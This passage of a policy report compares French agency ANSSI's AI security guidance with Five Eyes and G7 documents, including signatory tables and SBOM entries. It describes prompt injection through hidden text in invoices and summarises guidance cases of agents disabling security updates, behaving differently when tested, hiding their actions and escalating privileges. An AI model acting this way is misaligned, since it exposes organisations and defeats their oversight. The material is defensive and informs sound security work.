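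Sandboxing means running something in an isolated space. The agent could open each attachment in a sandbox with no access to the rest of the network, in case the file also contains malicious software. Monitoring would give the security team a record of what the agent read and did, an alert when it tries something unusual, and a way to switch the agent off.

The last two principles are mostly about people. With threat intelligence, the retailer would learn that fraudsters have started to hide text in invoices, ideally before it receives such an invoice. Awareness would help the clerk who approves the payment. If the agent reports that a supplier has changed banks, the clerk should ring the supplier on a number already on file, not the one on the invoice.

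The summary page for ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) also stresses human supervision of critical decisions and calls for the system's decision-making to be transparent. Conference slides by Markus Kühn of the BSI, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (2025), summarise the paper as warning that blind trust in an LLM's output is dangerous and that full autonomy without human oversight is inadvisable.

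Most of these measures are already in the NCSC and CISA guidelines, which recommend least privilege, logging and checks on inputs. The new element is that the retailer assumes an attacker may already control its agent, and designs the rest of the system accordingly. Like the 2023 guidelines, the paper does not prescribe particular technologies, so the retailer still has to decide how strict each restriction should be.

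### From builders to users

The slides also show how the audience changed. Kühn listed providers as the focus of the 2023 guidelines, managers and developers as the readers of the coding paper, and system architects, operators and public authorities as the readers of the zero trust paper. But the April 2024 guide already had recommendations for organisations that only subscribe to someone else's AI service, such as regularly reviewing which emails and files the service can open, and the February 2025 analysis still addressed developers alongside users and operators.

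The most likely explanation is ANSSI's job, since most of the organisations it helps protect are more likely to buy a model and connect it to their files than to train one. The technology also changed. A chatbot that only answers questions can leak data or mislead people, but an attacker can do much more with one that can send emails and make payments.

ANSSI published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a guide to securing AI agents, on 30 October 2026. It belongs to a series of short documents that give security managers and architects key practices and refer them to longer guides for the details. ANSSI says it may update documents in the series as it gains experience and as threats and technologies change.

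On 17 November 2026, ANSSI published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a guide to how retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems access, select and use outside information. In 2024 ANSSI had described RAG as a way to respect users' access rights, but the technique has its own risks, since anyone who can alter the documents can influence the answers. According to ANSSI, attacks on the components of these systems are already public, and attackers have used some of them.

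The 2024 guide remains in use alongside the newer ones. In a report on how attackers use AI, ANSSI (2026) still referred organisations to it for advice on deploying LLMs.

ANSSI has also considered what AI means for encryption. On 4 December 2026 it responded to four papers that the AI company Anthropic had published three days earlier on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The papers included a new quantum attack, which ANSSI judged far too slow to threaten the standards in practice. ANSSI repeated its advice to combine the new methods with established ones, so that a breakthrough against one does not expose the data. It also repeated its advice to move all sensitive systems to quantum-resistant encryption by the end of 2030.

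## Which later allied documents did France sign, and which appeared without it?

The table lists the main AI security documents that agencies from several countries have issued jointly since November 2023. It leaves out the two papers that ANSSI wrote with only the BSI.

| Date | Document | Lead | Did ANSSI sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | NCSC and CISA | Yes |
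| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australian Cyber Security Centre | No |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | US National Security Agency (NSA) | No |
| February 2025 | *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* | ANSSI | Yes |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | No |
| June 2025 | G7 vision of an SBOM for AI | Italy's cybersecurity agency (ACN) and the BSI | Yes, as a member of the G7 group |
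| December 2025 | Principles for AI in operational technology | CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre | No |
| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Cyber Security Centre | No |
| May 2026 | *SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements* | ACN and the BSI | Yes |
| May 2026 | G7 cybersecurity declaration | ANSSI, as chair | Yes |
| June 2026 | Call to action on AI preparedness | Heads of the Five Eyes agencies | No |
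| July 2026 | Minimum elements for an SBOM (all software) | CISA | Yes |

ANSSI signed six of the twelve listed documents. After the 2023 guidelines, however, it signed none that were specifically about AI and led by a Five Eyes agency. The American document it signed in July 2026 is about software in general.

The four papers of 2024 and 2025 that lack ANSSI's name each expand on part of the 2023 guidelines. They cover the use of AI products, the deployment of models that somebody else built, the protection of data, and AI in the systems that run factories and power stations. Only Five Eyes agencies wrote the two NSA papers, while Germany's BSI joined the other two. ANSSI's own list of joint publications is consistent with the table, since it has no entries between a statement on cloud services in November 2025 and the G7's SBOM in May 2026.

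### The signatories of 2023 and 2025

The 2023 guidelines, with 18 countries, and ANSSI's analysis for the Paris summit, with 19, have the longest lists, but the lists are quite different.

| | Countries |
|---|---|
| On both lists (10) | Canada, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, UK |
| Only in 2023 (8) | Australia, Chile, Czechia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, US |
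| Only in 2025 (9) | Finland, Greece, India, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia |

ANSSI gained support mostly within the EU. Eight of the nine newcomers belong to the EU, and the number of EU members among the supporters rose from six to 13. India, the ninth, co-chaired the Paris summit. ANSSI also drew on its partners' work, and its reading list includes guides from the Netherlands, Singapore, India and Germany.

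The United States' absence is the most striking change, because CISA had led the 2023 guidelines that ANSSI was building on. The analysis came out less than three weeks after a new American administration took office, which may have made it hard for any US agency to sign, but that would not explain why Australia, New Zealand and Japan are also missing. The British and Canadian agencies both signed, so the Five Eyes did not stay away as a group. A few days after the NCSC signed, however, the British government declined to sign the summit's political declaration.

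### The G7 route

France is not a member of the Five Eyes, but it works regularly with the US, the UK, Canada and Japan through the G7. According to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*, the member states set up the group in 2024 on Italy's initiative. The country holding the G7 presidency chairs the group, so ANSSI became chair on 1 January 2026 and the United States follows in 2027.

The group's most detailed work on AI concerns SBOMs. An ordinary SBOM tells a company which software libraries it depends on, but not which data a model learned from. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group therefore agreed on 50 additional entries for AI systems, in seven groups. For the retailer's customer-service assistant, some of them might look like this:

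| Group | Number of entries | Sample for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (about the list itself) | 10 | Author: the retailer. Version 1.2.0, made after the software was built |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components: language model, order database, refund program. Order details pass from the database to the model |
| Models | 13 | Fine-tuned from a named open model. Hash of the weights, licence, known weaknesses |
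| Datasets | 10 | Past customer conversations from the shop's chat window. Contains personal data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software libraries needed to run the system. Link to a list of the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Filter against prompt injection, access controls, link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of tests against manipulation. Share of time the system is up |

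Suppose the model's publisher discovers that somebody swapped the weights on its download page for two days in March. The retailer can compare the hash in its list with the hash of the bad file and find out in minutes whether it has that file. Without the list, an employee would have to work out who downloaded the model, when, and whether anyone had changed it since.

The list's usefulness depends on the information in it. The publisher of a free model may not reveal its training data. No entry is mandatory, and the G7 agencies allow authors to mark some entries, such as a missing version number or hash, as unknown. The agencies also accept that an SBOM does little by itself and that companies need to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

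They considered an entry for how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out because jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently. This is a significant gap, because a security manager needs to know whether the assistant only explains the refund policy or can also pay refunds to judge the damage an attacker could do. The manager would have to piece this together from clues in the entries on components and data flows.

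ANSSI seems to have played a modest part in this work. It published the document jointly with the six other national agencies, in collaboration with the European Commission, but the Italian and German agencies led the project. ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), congratulated those two agencies on the negotiation. The joint document lists only three references, including the 2023 guidelines.

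ANSSI also co-authored the American update on SBOMs for all software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), dated 29 July, replaced a list from 2021. The update applies to AI software but leaves AI-specific entries to others, so a company would need both lists. The two fit together well because they share much of the wording for the basic entries. The web edition, CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, lists authors from 14 countries, including France but not the UK.

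### The 2026 declaration and what followed

ANSSI hosted the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's plenary meeting in Paris on 27 May 2026. In a declaration that day, the group (2026) set four priorities for the French presidency: encryption that can withstand quantum computers, the risks advanced AI poses and faces, the security of telecoms networks, and that of small and medium-sized companies.

The passage on AI describes it as both a target and a weapon. The agencies name poisoned models, compromised software suppliers and stolen data as risks to AI systems. They also expect attackers to automate more of their work. In response, they give the familiar advice to apply basic cybersecurity principles, modernise old systems and patch the most dangerous vulnerabilities first. They think AI that finds vulnerabilities or writes code makes these measures more important.

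The declaration's advice on securing AI systems is cautious. The agencies say that "regulation, policies or guidance" can help "as appropriate", wording that suits both the EU, which has an AI Act, and governments that prefer voluntary measures. They suggest that countries could look to standards that exist or are still in development, but do not name any, even though ETSI had adopted its European Standard more than five months earlier.

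The section on small companies covers secure by design again, this time with France as chair. The agencies want governments to expect technology vendors to secure the products that small companies use.

The group planned to finish its work at a second meeting in the autumn, but no result of that meeting is publicly known. In early September, ANSSI (2026) and its G7 partners published a call to action on quantum-resistant encryption, not AI. Poireault (2026) reported in *G7 Urges Fast-Track on Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity Rules* that they urged governments to adopt national strategies for switching to it.

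President Emmanuel Macron also held talks on AI that autumn, with around 50 participants in Paris and online. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities, Warns of ‘Real Risks’ to* (2026), Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. No cybersecurity agency is known to have signed anything at the talks, and no other joint statement specifically on AI from the second half of 2026 has come to light with ANSSI's name on it.

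### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, less than four weeks before the Paris meeting, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it had written with the NSA and the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre belongs to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), and the guidance appeared under its name as ASD’s ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies sort the risks into five groups, most of which they illustrate with invented cases:

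- **Privilege.** A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and can then approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the payments.
- **Design and configuration.** A customer-support agent checks permissions once, when it starts, and relies on the answer from then on. An attacker who takes over an add-on can use those old permissions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
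- **Behaviour.** An agent with the task of keeping a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during tests or hide what they have done.
- **Structure.** One agent in a chain makes something up, and the next ones accept it as true. The error spreads through systems that work properly on their own.
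- **Accountability.** Several agents handle a payment and it goes wrong. The logs are long and scattered, so nobody can tell which agent or design decision was responsible.

Much of the advice is about identity and permissions. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. The system should check permissions at every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and a person should review any request to delete logs. The designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that makes this decision could skip the check. The agencies recommend starting with limited access and widening it only as tests and experience justify.

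The strictest advice in the guidance is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This is hard to reconcile with the opening, where the agencies observe that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical functions. The agencies also make several recommendations about high-stakes actions, which organisations would hardly need if they followed the strictest advice. That advice is perhaps best understood as a starting point for organisations new to agents.

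The heads of the Five Eyes agencies followed on 22 June with a call to action about attackers who use the most advanced AI models. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) reported their warning that AI would greatly strengthen offensive hacking. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI*, New Zealand's NCSC said organisations should prepare for many more vulnerabilities and incidents, and asked their leaders to give security chiefs authority and resources. France and three of the five countries had already agreed to a milder version of this warning in the G7 declaration.

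### Does French guidance differ?

ANSSI gives the same advice as the Five Eyes guidance on the main points, including that agents should have as few permissions as possible and that a person should approve critical actions. Its zero trust paper with the BSI came out nearly nine months before the Five Eyes guidance.

ANSSI sets no general limit on the tasks an agent may do, because its 2025 analysis makes the agent's autonomy depend on the risk. Its approach would allow the retailer's accounts agent if a clerk approves each payment. A literal reading of the Five Eyes rule would exclude the agent because payment details are sensitive. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because the Five Eyes agencies also describe how to include human approval in such a process.

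The Five Eyes agencies go further than ANSSI on what an agent might do without an attacker. ANSSI's framework is about attackers, so it doesn't easily cover an agent that turns off updates to meet its target. The Five Eyes agencies treat this as a security problem in its own right and ask developers to test for it. They have the better argument, since the missing updates leave the company exposed whether an attacker or the agent turned them off.

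They also let AI check AI more readily than ANSSI does. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Several agents might catch a random error, but if they all run on the same model, one well-written prompt injection could fool them all.

ANSSI pays more attention to dependence on suppliers than the Five Eyes guidance does. Its 2025 questions cover a supplier's finances and the customer's ability to get its data back. The Five Eyes guidance has no real equivalent, and its advice on outside components mostly covers the risk that they could be malicious or faulty.

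ANSSI did not publish its own guide to agents until October 2026. Earlier that year, Campus Cyber's *Guide d’implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2026), written to help organisations apply ANSSI's 2024 guide, explicitly excluded agents. The Five Eyes agencies may therefore have found little French work to draw on, although the zero trust paper was available. Their reading list includes the 2023 guidelines, ETSI's standard and the G7's first SBOM paper, but nothing by ANSSI alone or with the BSI.

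### Possible reasons for the pattern

No agency has explained why ANSSI's name is on some documents and missing from others, so any reason is a hypothesis.

The obvious explanation for France's absence from some of these documents is that it does not belong to the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes agencies have long written documents together, and a text for five countries is quicker to clear than one for 18. This explanation fits the two NSA papers, the agent guidance and the June call to action, which only Five Eyes agencies signed. It does not fit the papers of January 2024 and December 2025, because Germany's BSI signed both and Germany is not a member either.

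EU law may also influence which papers ANSSI signs. ANSSI has to help French organisations comply with European rules, and may prefer to write with agencies in the same position. That would explain why many EU countries backed its 2025 analysis. EU law may also have encouraged ANSSI to work on SBOMs, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to supply them, and a shared format would save French companies from producing two versions. But EU law applies in Germany too, so it cannot explain why the BSI signed papers that ANSSI did not.

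The lead agency's choices probably explain more, since it decides whom to ask and how long to wait for an answer. CISA brought many countries, including France, into its SBOM update, while the NSA worked with only a few partners. When ANSSI led, it gathered mostly Europeans, and France has a seat in the G7 whoever leads. It is still unclear why ANSSI did not sign the two papers that the BSI signed. The lead agencies may never have asked ANSSI, or it may have declined because it was preparing its own guidance or had too few people to review another draft.
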